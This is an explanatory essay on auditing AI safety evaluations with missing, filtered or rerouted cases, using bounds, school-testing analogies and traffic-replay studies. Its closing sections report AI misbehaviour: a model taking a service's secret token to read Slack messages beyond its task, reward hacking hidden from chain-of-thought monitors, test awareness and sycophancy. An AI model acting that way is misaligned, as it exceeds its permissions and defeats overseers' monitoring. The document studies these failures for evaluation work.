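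Zhu, Liu and Gu (2026), in *BioDisclose*, show how much this matters. They sent five models 480 prompts that try to obtain restricted biomedical information. OpenAI's system blocked 93 of the prompts for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the model gave detailed answers to 103 of the other 387:

| Treatment of the 93 blocked prompts | Calculation | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as safe | 103 / 480 | 21.5% |
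| Dropped | 103 / 387 | 26.6% |
| Counted as unsafe | 196 / 480 | 40.8% |

Zhu and colleagues use 21.5% as their main result because they are testing the deployed system, and they report 26.6% as a check. The 40.8% figure is the worst possible result for the model without the filter. At that rate, GPT-5.6 Sol would rank behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had an unsafe rate of 36.7% and no blocked prompts.

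The 26.6% unsafe rate covers only the prompts that got past the filter, so it may not match the model's unsafe rate without the filter. If the filter caught the most dangerous requests, the model might have done worse on them, or it might have done better, because blatant requests are often the easiest to refuse.

### Worst-case bounds

An auditor who doesn't know how the missing cases would have turned out can still calculate the lowest and highest possible scores:

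lowest = safe cases / all cases

highest = (safe cases + missing cases) / all cases

Suppose a developer gives 1,000 prompts to an old model and a new one:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Graded | 900 | 950 |
| Unsafe | 27 | 19 |
| Safe | 873 | 931 |
| Missing | 100 | 50 |
| Reported score | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| Lowest possible score | 87.3% | 93.1% |
| Highest possible score | 97.3% | 98.1% |

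The developer reports a gain of one point. The true change could be anything from a loss of 4.2 points (97.3% to 93.1%) to a gain of 10.8 points (87.3% to 98.1%), so establishing a gain requires some assumption about the missing cases. A model's lowest and highest possible scores always differ by the share of cases that are missing. When the reported gain is one point, even a few missing cases in a hundred can leave it unclear whether the score rose or fell.

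The auditor can then calculate how many missing cases the new model would have to fail to reverse the result. If the old model would have failed 3 of its 100 missing cases, the same rate as on its graded cases, its total would be 30 unsafe responses. To do worse, the new model would need to fail at least 12 of its 50 missing cases, a rate of 24%, compared with 2% on its graded cases. That rate would be surprising if the cases are missing because a server crashed, but quite possible if a filter blocked the hardest biology prompts. The reason for each loss, which the case-flow table records, therefore affects how seriously to take the worst case.

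### Kentucky's excluded pupils

Education researchers had this problem with the National Assessment of Educational Progress, from which schools can exclude some pupils with disabilities or limited English. Between 1994 and 1998, Kentucky's fourth-grade reading average rose by 5.9 points, but the share of pupils excluded also rose, from about 4% to 9%.

The Educational Testing Service first tried a worst-case adjustment, removing the lowest-scoring pupils with disabilities or limited English from each state's 1994 results until the exclusion rate matched that of 1998. In Kentucky, removing every tested pupil with a disability was not enough, so it also removed the lowest-scoring of the other pupils. Kentucky's gain was then no longer statistically significant.

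Wise's *Impact of Exclusion Rates on NAEP 1994 to 1998 Grade 4 Reading* (1999) had better evidence, because the excluded pupils had taken Kentucky's own state test. Wise matched them to state records by school, disability, age and other details, and found they had scored less than half a standard deviation below average. Adding back enough of these pupils to restore the 1994 exclusion rate reduced the gain only slightly, to between 5.1 and 5.4 points, and it remained significant. The adjusted gain may be slightly too high, since the state test allowed some forms of help that the national test did not.

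The worst case was possible, but the true result was far from it. An auditor should therefore try to recover the missing results before relying on bounds. The developer can rerun crashed tasks, have people read the ungraded responses, and privately test the blocked prompts with the filter off. OpenAI gave SecureBio that kind of access to an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Full-population estimates

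Donald McLaughlin developed a way to estimate excluded pupils' scores in every state that took part in the national assessment. Its main assumption, according to NAEP's *Investigating the Potential Effects of Exclusion Rates on Assessment Results*, is that excluded pupils would have done as well as tested pupils with similar disabilities, English proficiency and backgrounds. Averaging the tested pupils' real scores together with the excluded pupils' predicted scores gives an estimate for the full population.

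The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), which runs the assessment, published these estimates alongside the official results. NCES's *A Closer Look at Exclusion and Accommodations as Related to Assessment Results* cautions that they are not official and that the methods were still under development. The table gives some of the changes in reading scores between 2005 and 2007, with an asterisk for those that were statistically significant:

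| Jurisdiction | Reported change | Full-population estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Alabama | +8.6* | +7.9* |
| District of Columbia | +6.3* | +3.1 |
| Maryland | +4.8* | +3.2 |
| Pennsylvania | +3.6* | +3.2 |
| Mississippi | +3.4* | +4.4* |
| Louisiana | −1.8 | +2.0 |

Of the 52 jurisdictions NCES listed, 18 had significant reported gains, but 10 of those gains were not significant in the full-population estimates. Some of the ten may still be real. Pennsylvania's gain shrank by less than half a point, whereas the District of Columbia's halved. The adjustment reduced the change in 39 jurisdictions and increased it in 12, so it isn't just a penalty for excluding pupils. In Louisiana it turned a small fall into a small rise, although neither was significant.

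NAEP found that states whose exclusion rates had risen most between 2003 and 2005 tended to report larger score gains, with a correlation of 0.63 in fourth-grade reading. But states that excluded more pupils in 2005 did not have noticeably higher scores that year. A safety auditor should likewise worry most when the share of missing cases changes between reports.

The equivalent for a safety test is to predict each missing result from graded cases of the same category, language and difficulty. If all the missing cases in the 1,000-prompt example are about biology, and each model fails 10% of the graded biology cases, the old model would have 10 more failures and the new one 5 more. Their scores would be 96.3% and 97.6%, a gain of 1.3 points, which is slightly more than the developer reported. This estimate is reliable only if the missing biology cases resemble the graded ones, which is doubtful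 if they are missing because a filter blocked them.

Excluded pupils can also turn out stronger than expected. In 2009 the District of Columbia excluded 68% of its pupils with disabilities from the reading test. *Often Excluded, More Special-Needs Students Taking NAEP* (Maxwell and Shah, 2011) reports that by 2011 the district had cut this to 17% in fourth grade and 12% in eighth grade, yet scores barely moved. By then the test's governing board had asked states to test 95% of all sampled pupils and 85% of those with disabilities or limited English. Forty states met the first target in reading, but far fewer met the second. Developers could set similar targets for the share of cases graded, both overall and in each harm category.

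### Absent pupils in Chile

Testing more cases doesn't guarantee a fairer sample. In *Distorted quality signals in school markets*, Cuesta, González and Larroulet Philippi (2020) found that overall attendance at Chilean schools rose from about 92% on ordinary days to 95% on the day of the national test, but it rose by 3 percentage points among strong pupils and fell by 2 points among weak ones.

Cuesta and colleagues used multiple imputation, which fills each gap with several plausible values, to predict absent pupils' scores from their school grades and other data. Absences distorted school averages by 2.7 points on average, on a test with a mean of about 255. The distortion was about one point or less at half the schools but at least 7.7 points at a tenth of them. The researchers estimate that 13% of the money for teacher bonuses went to the wrong schools because of these distortions.

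The size of the problem varies between tests. *Beyond Exclusion* (Bennett, Neilson and Rojas Souyet, 2026) found that test days reduced attendance among the weakest second-graders by around 7 points, but that this effect had disappeared by sixth grade. It also found that filling in missing results can leave a large error for an individual school even if it reduces the average bias. An auditor who fills in missing results for a single model faces the same risk, and should give worst-case bounds alongside the estimate.

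### Lee bounds

In *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (2008), the economist David Lee found a way to narrow worst-case bounds without predicting any individual result. He studied Job Corps, a US programme that trains disadvantaged young people. An experiment had assigned applicants at random, but he could observe wages only for people with jobs, and the training affected who had a job. After four years, over 40% of the sample had no job. The worst-case bounds for the effect on wages ran from −75% to +80%, too wide to be useful.

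Lee also assumes that the programme changes who has a job in only one direction. If training brings some people into work and keeps nobody out, the trained workers are people who would have had jobs anyway plus some extra workers. Lee can't identify the extra workers but can calculate how many there are. Removing that many of the highest earners from the trained group gives the lowest possible average wage for those who would have worked anyway, and removing that many of the lowest earners gives the highest. With these bounds, the data ruled out wage effects below −3.7% or above 11.2% after four years.

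For the 1,000-prompt example, the equivalent assumption is that every case graded for the old model was also graded for the new one. The new model then has 50 extra graded cases, or 5.3% of its 950, and the calculation goes as follows:

1. If the 50 extra cases were all safe, the new model has 881 safe responses on the other 900, or 97.9%.
2. If they included all 19 unsafe responses, it has 900 safe responses on the other 900, or 100%.
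3. The old model scored 97.0% on those 900 cases, so the gain is between 0.9 and 3.0 points.

Under this assumption, the new model did better on the 900 cases, but the difference could still be due to chance. At the lower end, the comparison is 19 failures against 27, and if the two models failed entirely different cases, the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of about 0.3. The result also doesn't show how the new model would do on the 100 cases missing from the old model's results.

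The assumption can easily be wrong. Suppose the old model's missing cases were tasks that ran out of time, and the new model has a longer time limit but also a new biology filter. Some cases that the developer graded for the old model would then be missing for the new one. In the worst case, the two models would share only 850 graded cases. Lee describes a method by Zhang and Rubin (2003) that allows for this. Here, it gives a range from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 3.2, so the direction of the change is again uncertain.

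Equal numbers don't solve the problem either. If each model has 50 missing cases, they may be 50 different ones.

Semenova (2020), in *Better Lee Bounds*, found that the assumption fails in Lee's own example, Job Corps, and replaced it with a weaker one that needs to hold only among people with similar characteristics. A safety auditor could similarly calculate the bounds within each harm category, which would allow for biology cases going missing more often for the new model while coding cases go missing less often. Okamoto (2023), in *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds*, relaxes the assumption differently, requiring it to hold only in terms of probability.

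An economist cannot observe the same person both with and without training, so the assumption is hard to test. An AI developer, however, can give both models the same prompts and list which ones are missing for each. If the developer shares that list and the verdicts, the auditor can compare the models on the cases graded for both. Lee bounds are useful when a report gives only totals, or when the two models answered separate random samples from the same pool.

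### Perfect scores on AIR-BENCH Live

*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies, tested 14 models on 2,680 harmful prompts in four languages. A grader gave 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 only because their providers' moderation systems blocked every prompt before the model could answer. The other 12 models scored between 0.17 and 0.89.

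The researchers state this clearly and leave the two perfect scores out of the range in their abstract. A reader who saw only the results table could still conclude that Opus 4.8 is safer than Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 0.89. The worst-case bounds on the underlying Opus 4.8 model's score run from 0 to 1, so the test provides no information about that model's safety. The result does describe what happened to anyone who sent these prompts through the same service.

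Even as a test of the service, a perfect score needs checking. OpenAI's system blocked only 19% of the BioDisclose prompts for a later model. The two sets of prompts are quite different, but the gap is a reason to read the error messages and confirm that they all came from safety filters. An auditor would also want to know how many harmless requests the filter blocks.

Blocked models can also distort an average across models. The new prompts lowered scores by an average of 0.06 compared with the 2024 version of the benchmark. That average includes GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which scored 1.00 on both versions and so showed no change. Without them, the average fall is 0.07.

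### Claude Fable 5 in independent tests

Anthropic's filters for Fable 5 screened prompts about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI model engineering. Testers using Anthropic's API got a refusal for a flagged prompt unless they chose to have Opus 4.8 answer it. Vals AI turned on this fallback because the refusal rate was so high, according to its *Claude Fable 5*.

The effect depended heavily on the subject. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gives Vals AI's scores under both rules:

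| Test | Opus 4.8 answers refused prompts | Refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th. Neither score measures its knowledge of science. The 37.6-point difference between the scores is the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. Fable 5 refused between 37.6% and 44.4% of the questions, depending on how many of those Opus 4.8 got wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was therefore between 89% and 100%.

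For Agents' Last Exam, the testers also compared models on only the tasks that Fable 5 had completed without Opus 4.8. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of these and GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%. When the testers included the tasks that Opus 4.8 had worked on, Fable 5's score fell to 22.0% and GPT-5.5's rose to 24.0%, widening the gap from one point to two. It is fair to compare both models on the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone, but those tasks leave out most of the subjects that the filters flag.

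Scoring two models under different rules can reverse a result. Vals AI gave Fable 5 a score of 80.52% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, with fallback to another model on. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports 85.02% for the newer model with fallback, or 79.03% if tasks where another model helped count as failures. The score rises by 4.5 points with fallback on for both models, but comparing 80.52% with 79.03% would show a fall of 1.5 points.

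The 4.5-point gain is also somewhat uncertain, because other models helped with 23 of Fable 5.1's 267 tasks. The two scores imply that 16 of those 23 succeeded, and these account for 6 points, more than the whole gain. Fable 5.1 could also fall back on Claude Opus 5, a newer model than Opus 4.8, so some of the improvement may have come from a better fallback model.

Testers also measure fallback in different units. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on 2% of tasks in GDPval-AA, a test of office work, and on about 8% across its Intelligence Index. For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis instead reported that fallback models wrote about 4% of the output tokens, the pieces of text that models generate. The figures of 8% and 4% don't show that fallback became half as common, because a refused task may need much more or much less text than an average one.

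### Refusals in tests of ability and accuracy

In a test of dangerous abilities, counting refusals as failures can make a model look less capable than it is. A model that refuses a question about growing a virus may be able to answer it, and may do so if the request is worded differently. OpenAI therefore reports two scores for its test of hands-on biology knowledge, one of which counts all refusals and deliberately limited answers as successes. GPT-5.5 Instant scored just above the expert baseline of 80% on that measure and below it on the other. OpenAI treated the model as highly capable in biology, which is the cautious choice when the two scores fall on opposite sides of a threshold.

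OpenAI didn't run six of the 40 CVE-Bench tasks, which creates a similar gap. If a model solved 80% of the other 34, its score on all 40 could be anywhere from 68% to 83%. Scores on the same 34 tasks can still be compared with one another, but not with a score that another tester measured on the full set.

Tests of factual accuracy have the opposite problem, because a model can avoid mistakes by declining to answer. Here are two hypothetical models that each face 100 questions:

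| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 75 |
| Wrong | 10 | 12 |
| Unanswered | 40 | 13 |
| Wrong answers / all questions | 10% | 12% |
| Wrong answers / questions answered | 16.7% | 13.8% |
| Wrong answers / questions not answered correctly | 20% | 48% |

Someone could call any of the last three rows a hallucination rate. Model B looks slightly worse by one measure, better by another and much worse by the third. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5's hallucination rate rose to 50% because the model answers more often when it is uncertain. This means that half of its answers are wrong only if the denominator is the number of questions answered. A report should give the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and unanswered questions so that readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

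### Testing the model or the whole product

Many of these choices depend on what the evaluator wants to test. A blocked prompt is a safety success in a test of the whole product but a missing case in a test of the model.

OpenAI reported both kinds of result for GPT-5.5 Instant. On a difficult set of artificial biology conversations, the model alone responded safely to fewer than half, far below earlier models. OpenAI then tested the models together with the automated monitors that interrupt harmful conversations:

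| Model | Model alone | With monitors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.894 | 0.974 |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 0.813 | 0.949 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.481 | 0.923 |

The monitors prevented about 85% of GPT-5.5 Instant's unsafe responses, but 7.7% of its responses were still unsafe, about three times the 2.6% for GPT-5.4 Thinking with monitors. GPT-5.5 Instant is therefore less safe than GPT-5.4 Thinking on this set, by 41.3 points without monitors and 5.1 points with them. But a reader who compared GPT-5.4 Thinking without monitors (0.894) to GPT-5.5 Instant with them (0.923) would find a gain of 2.9 points.

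The score with monitors is closer to what users experience. The score for the model alone shows how much safety depends on the monitors, which matters if an attacker gets around them or they stop working. It also helps developers see a decline in the model's own safety that good monitors would hide.

The difference also matters for tests of dangerous abilities. Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed much like Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests because Fable 5's filters caught the requests and passed them to Opus 4.8. That result is relevant to the risk from ordinary public access, but it would greatly understate the risk if someone obtained Fable 5 without its filters.

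A product's score can also change while the model stays the same, as may have happened with Fable 5 on claude.ai. Evaluators should therefore record which safeguards were on. If an old report covers only the model and a new one covers only the whole product, the auditor should ask for the missing score and not treat the difference as a gain.

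## Safety rates measured on real user traffic

The tests discussed so far use cases that a developer collected and could reuse. Developers also estimate how often their models respond badly in real conversations, since a test made of difficult prompts can't show how common failures are in ordinary use. But these conversations vary from one estimate to the next, because users come and go, their questions change, and the developer changes the product around the model. Any of these changes can lower the rate of bad responses even if the model is no safer.

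*On education miracles in general (and those in Mississippi in particular)* (Wainer, Grabovsky and Robinson, 2026) describes an extreme version of this in New Orleans schools. Hurricane Katrina displaced many pupils from the city's poorest areas, and average test scores rose immediately, although no pupil's own score had improved.

### How a traffic rate can fall

Growth in harmless use can lower a chatbot's failure rate even if the model hasn't become safer. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a month. Users mention suicidal thoughts in 10,000 of them, and the model responds badly in 5% of those, or 500. The rate is 50 bad conversations per million. If the chatbot then becomes popular for homework and total conversations double, the rate halves to 25 per million, but there are still 500 bad conversations a month. A developer can avoid this by publishing the number of failures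 and the failure rate among sensitive conversations.

Banning accounts removes some of the most difficult conversations from the traffic being measured. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists account enforcement among the company's safety measures. Suppose 200 of 10,000 conversations come from people trying to break a model, and they succeed in 20% of them. The model also fails in 10 of the other conversations, for a total of 50 failures, or 0.5%. If the developer bans the accounts behind half of the attacks, 30 failures remain in 9,900 conversations, or 0.3%. The product is safer because fewer people get harmful help, but the model is as easy to break as before, and banned users may open new accounts.

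New rules for minors can raise or lower the measured rate of unsafe answers. OpenAI sets stricter limits on topics such as sexual content and emotional reliance for users it believes are under 18, and trains GPT-6 Astra not to engage in romantic roleplay with them. If the grader applies the stricter rules, some answers that used to pass will count as unsafe, and the rate will rise. If teenagers stop attempting roleplay and ask about homework instead, some of the riskiest conversations will disappear, and the rate will fall. Grading old and new traffic under the same rules removes the first effect but not the second.

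A rate can also fall because the developer's detector misses more failures, or because the product sends difficult prompts to a different model.

### A routing example

Since the launch of GPT-5, ChatGPT has used a router to send each question to a fast model or a slower reasoning model. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a router for safety as well. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the system may switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, one message at a time (quoted in Willison, 2025).

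Suppose a fast model gets 900 ordinary prompts, of which it fails 1%, and 100 sensitive prompts, of which it fails 10%. A slow model gets 100 very difficult prompts and fails 30%. The developer then sends the 100 sensitive prompts to the slow model, which also fails 10% of them:

| | Fast model | Slow model | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 19 of 1,000 (1.9%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 49 of 1,100 (4.5%) |
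| After | 9 of 900 (1.0%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 49 of 1,100 (4.5%) |

Both models' failure rates fall because the sensitive prompts were harder than the fast model's average prompt and easier than the slow model's, but the total number of failures stays the same. Statisticians call this the Will Rogers phenomenon, after a joke attributed to the American comedian about migrants who raised the average intelligence of both the state they left and the state they moved to.

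Routing can also prevent failures. If the slow model failed only 4% of the sensitive prompts, the total would fall from 49 to 43. The fast model's rate would be 1.0% in either case, so it can't show whether routing helped. An auditor needs the rate for both models together, or the rate on sensitive prompts regardless of which model answered. When each message is routed separately, one conversation can contain replies from two models, so it doesn't clearly belong to either.

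Schools can also change who is tested by routing pupils into different classes. Wainer and colleagues cite an investigation of Houston's school district, where the share of pupils meeting state standards rose by 17 percentage points in biology and 23 in algebra. The district had moved thousands of pupils into less rigorous classes, which delayed their tests by at least a year.

### The dispute over Mississippi's reading scores

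Mississippi's rank in fourth-grade reading on the National Assessment rose from 49th in 2013 to a tie for 8th in 2024. A 2013 state law, the Literacy-Based Promotion Act, improved reading instruction but also required many weak readers to repeat third grade. Researchers disagree about how much of the gain came from better reading and how much from keeping weak readers out of fourth grade.

Wainer and colleagues attribute most of it to the pupils held back. The state held back 9.6% of third-graders in 2018–19, 9.4% in 2021–22 and 7.2% in 2022–23. If scores follow a bell curve and the lowest-scoring share p is missing, the average rises by

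φ(z) / (1 − p)

standard deviations, where z is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p below it, and φ(z) is the height of the curve there. Holding back 9.6% gives a rise of 0.19, and 7.2% gives 0.15. Wainer and colleagues put the effect at 0.25 or more because schools also hold pupils back in earlier grades, though they don't know how the rates combine. A rise of 0.25 would require about 13.5% of pupils to be missing.

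They also point out that Mississippi tied for only 42nd in eighth-grade reading in 2024, and that its fourth-grade scores were already rising before the law. The eighth-grade result is a good reason to doubt that the gains last, but it doesn't show that they were never real, since early gains in reading can fade.

The formula probably overstates the effect considerably, because it treats pupils who are held back as if they never took the test. Most take it a year later, when they reach fourth grade. Each fourth grade is therefore missing some of its own weak readers but includes some from the year before, who are older and have had more teaching. If the extra year raised their scores by half a standard deviation, holding back 9.6% of pupils would raise the average by only about 0.05 standard deviations.

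According to the Mississippi Department of Education, only 918 of the 3,379 third-graders held back in 2018–19 were held back under the law for failing the reading test. Most of those who failed received exemptions and moved up. The 918 were 2.6% of all third-graders, and even if they had all been missing from the results, the formula would give a rise of only 0.06.

*Does State-Mandated Third-Grade Reading Retention Policy Improve Achievement?* (Mahmud, 2025) found that Mississippi's whole programme raised fourth-grade scores by 0.10 to 0.16 standard deviations. Mahmud also compared states that required pupils to be held back with states that had similar reading programmes but left the decision to schools. The requirement by itself had almost no effect (0.014, not statistically significant). This suggests that holding pupils back does not automatically produce large gains, but schools in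 the comparison states could hold pupils back too, so the requirement may not have changed how many were held back by much.

*Childhood and Education 17* also argues that the gains did not come from holding pupils back. It criticises Wainer and colleagues for saying, in an early version of their article, that Mississippi ranked last in fourth-grade maths, when it ranked 16th. They agreed to remove the claim, which had no bearing on the reading scores.

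Evidence about the pupils themselves is limited. ASCD's *New Findings on 3rd Grade Retention for Struggling Readers* describes a study of children who scored close to the cutoff in 2014–15. By sixth grade, those held back scored at the 62nd percentile in English on average, and those who narrowly moved up scored at the 20th. The Hechinger Report cautions that the difference was not statistically significant, even with over 4,000 pupils, and that the pupils held back also received intensive help with reading. They had also had an extra year of school by sixth grade.

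The dispute was still going on in July 2026, when Camilli (2026), in *NEPC Review*, assessed an insider's account of the reforms. The published evidence suggests that holding pupils back explains some of the gain but probably not most of it. Tracking each pupil from third grade to the test would allow a much better estimate. An AI developer can usually track its own cases this way, because its logs record which prompts it moved and which model answered them.

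### OpenAI's estimates for sensitive conversations

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how common three kinds of sensitive conversation were in ChatGPT. It also estimated how much less often its models gave responses that fell short of its standards after the company updated GPT-5:

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Fall in responses below standard |
|---|---|---|---|
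| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | About 80% |

These reductions are more informative about ordinary use than scores on OpenAI's deliberately difficult benchmarks. The mental health reduction also covers only challenging conversations on that topic, so growth in homework questions shouldn't affect it.

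But OpenAI doesn't describe randomly assigning users to the old and new models, so changes in users or the product could have contributed to the reductions. The company was also redirecting sensitive conversations to safer models around this time. It attributes the reductions for mental health and emotional reliance to the model update. For self-harm, it refers to "additional safeguards and the improved model", so that figure reflects the whole product more than the model.

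Rare conversations are also hard to detect. Suppose a million messages include 100 with real signs of psychosis or mania. A detector finds 90 of them but also flags 100 harmless messages. If the model responds badly to 18 of the 90 and to none of the harmless ones, its measured failure rate is 18 out of 190, or 9.5%. If a new version of the detector finds the same 90 but flags 300 harmless messages, the rate falls to 18 out of 390, or 4.6%. The rate roughly halves because the detector has become less precise, even though the model responds no better than before.

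OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on the reported rates of such rare events, and that its estimates may change as its methods and users' behaviour change. It could check whether changes in measurement contributed to the reductions by running one version of the detector on saved conversations from before and after the update. A real improvement is likely because the reductions are large and clinicians also preferred the new model's responses to GPT-4o's, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

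### Assigning users at random

The most direct way to remove the effect of changes in who uses the model is an A/B test, in which a developer randomly gives some users the old model and others the new one during the same period. A school holiday or a news story then affects both groups, and any initial differences between them are due to chance.

OpenAI used early A/B tests to measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. The company had withdrawn a version of GPT-4o over this problem in spring 2025. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI reports results from both fixed messages and real traffic, where a lower score is better:

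| Measurement | GPT-4o | Fast GPT-5 model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed messages | 0.145 | 0.052 | 64% lower |
| Real traffic, free users | Not given | Not given | 69% lower |
| Real traffic, paid users | Not given | Not given | 75% lower |

The reasoning version of GPT-5 scored 0.040 on the fixed messages. These messages can't change with the user population, and the A/B test covers questions that people actually asked, so the similar results from the two methods are good evidence of a substantial improvement. The two results are not fully independent, however. OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, and if it used a similar grader for these measurements, the model may have learned to satisfy that grader in particular.

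Random assignment makes the users comparable, but their conversations can still diverge. People who want flattery may write fewer messages to a model that doesn't provide it. OpenAI sampled responses, so conversations that invite flattery would then make up less of the new model's sample. Measuring the share of users who received a sycophantic response would help show whether this happened.

Routing can also undo the benefits of random assignment. If GPT-5's router was on during the early tests, it may have sent some of the fast model's most difficult prompts to the reasoning model, while GPT-4o answered every prompt from its group. The developer should therefore count every response that each group of users received, whichever model wrote it. Medical researchers likewise analyse patients in the group they were assigned to, even if some switched treatments.

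Like tests made of random prompts, A/B tests usually catch too few very rare failures to compare two models on those failures. They also expose real users to a new model before the developer knows how safe it is in practice, so they can't replace testing before release.

### Reweighting new traffic to the old mix

If a developer didn't run an A/B test, it can sort conversations into categories and give the new traffic the same mix as the old. This is equivalent to using the old weights in the decomposition of a score by harm category. Each new conversation gets the weight

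weight = category's share of old traffic / category's share of new traffic

Suppose sensitive conversations make up 2% of traffic in spring and 1% in autumn. In both periods, the model fails in 5% of sensitive conversations and 0.1% of the others. Its overall failure rate falls from 0.198% to 0.149%, a drop of about a quarter. To reweight the autumn traffic to match the spring mix, the developer counts each sensitive conversation twice and each of the others about 0.99 times. The autumn rate is then 0.198%, which correctly shows no change in the model.

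Like the decomposition, this method assumes that the cases in each category are as difficult as before. If the developer has banned the most persistent attackers, the remaining attacks may be easier to resist, and giving them more weight won't correct for the missing difficult ones. The categories must also mean the same thing in both periods, so the developer should sort all the conversations with the same version of its classifier. Large weights make the estimate less certain, because a few conversations then represent many.

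### Replaying the same traffic

A developer can also have both models write the next reply to the same saved conversations, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.5. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) studied this method at OpenAI using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. The researchers used the new replies to predict how often a model would misbehave, then checked the predictions by applying the same graders to real traffic after the model's release.

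They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour across several versions of GPT-5. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying traffic correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For disallowed content, they also compared replaying traffic with using OpenAI's failure-selected sets of challenging prompts. Replaying traffic was right 92% of the time, while the challenging prompts were right 54% of the time, little better than chance. A gain on a failure-selected set can therefore be a poor predictor of behaviour in ordinary use.

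The predicted rates were less accurate. Most were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, replaying traffic was no more accurate on average than assuming that nothing would change. The largest error was for a form of cheating OpenAI calls "calculator hacking", which it predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses but found in 35.2, about 21 times as many.

Williams and colleagues looked for the source of the errors by having GPT-5.4 continue conversations from two periods, one when GPT-5.2 was in use and one when GPT-5.4 was. The model and the test software were the same for both, so any difference in the results had to come from the conversations. The rate of one kind of misbehaviour differed by a factor of about 2.5. Most of the largest errors, however, came from the difficulty of reproducing ChatGPT's real environment, including the tools the model can use.

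They also found that rates often varied more while one model was in use than when a new model replaced it. Updates to the system prompt could explain some of this variation. A simple comparison of the weeks just before and after a release is therefore weak evidence about the model.

Replaying a single reply assumes that the user would have reached the same point with either model. A model that encourages a delusion early on might lead to a very different conversation from one that questions it. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve their estimates. Outside auditors without access to private logs can replay public chatbot conversations instead. Predictions based on one public collection, WildChat, were weaker but still informative.

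### The Codex simulation

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI applied the method to its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. It had both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol write the final turn of 54,218 past tasks, while another language model simulated their tools' responses. An automated monitor then rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without permission. In one example, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

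| Result | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at level 3 or above | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Tasks flagged at level 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Reasoning that showed awareness of a test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

Astra received 53% fewer severe flags than the other model on the same tasks, so a change in traffic can't explain the difference. The exact McNemar test gives a p-value below 0.001 however many flagged tasks the two models had in common. However, the monitor flagged Astra more often for searching for credentials, and OpenAI cautions that its employees' tasks differ from those of outside users.

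Astra may have behaved better partly because it recognised the simulation more often. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. This makes test awareness a less likely explanation, but doesn't rule out awareness that the model didn't write down.

### When the detector sees less

OpenAI says it identified misbehaviour in the Codex simulation by judging the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write before acting. In the same card, it says Astra's chain of thought is substantially less useful for monitoring than earlier models' and less likely to contain incriminating information. Some of the 53% reduction could therefore reflect misbehaviour the monitor missed.

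Astra's 34 flags are 47% of Sol's 73. If all the flags were correct, weaker detection of Astra's severe actions could explain the whole reduction only if the monitor caught less than half as large a share of them as of Sol's. For example, if it caught 80% of Sol's, it would have to catch only about 37% of Astra's. A gap that large is possible but would be surprising for actions such as deleting data, which usually leave evidence outside the model's reasoning. OpenAI's production monitor could find that evidence because it also reads the model's tool calls and their results. The reduction in deception is less certain, because an honest mistake and a deliberate lie can look the same without the reasoning.

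Google found a clear example of misbehaviour becoming less visible. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were forms of reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results from Google's safety report:

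| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who searched the reasoning for words about hacking would have reported a large improvement while the solutions were getting worse. Even a monitor that caught every openly discussed hack would have shown a misleading decline. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, from 100 to 126, it would have found 89 at the start and 80 at the end.

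In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Google's example came from a small run that was not part of any production model. OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra's reasoning, so the cause may be different for Astra. But whatever the cause, a monitor that relies on the reasoning will miss more misbehaviour when the reasoning reveals less.

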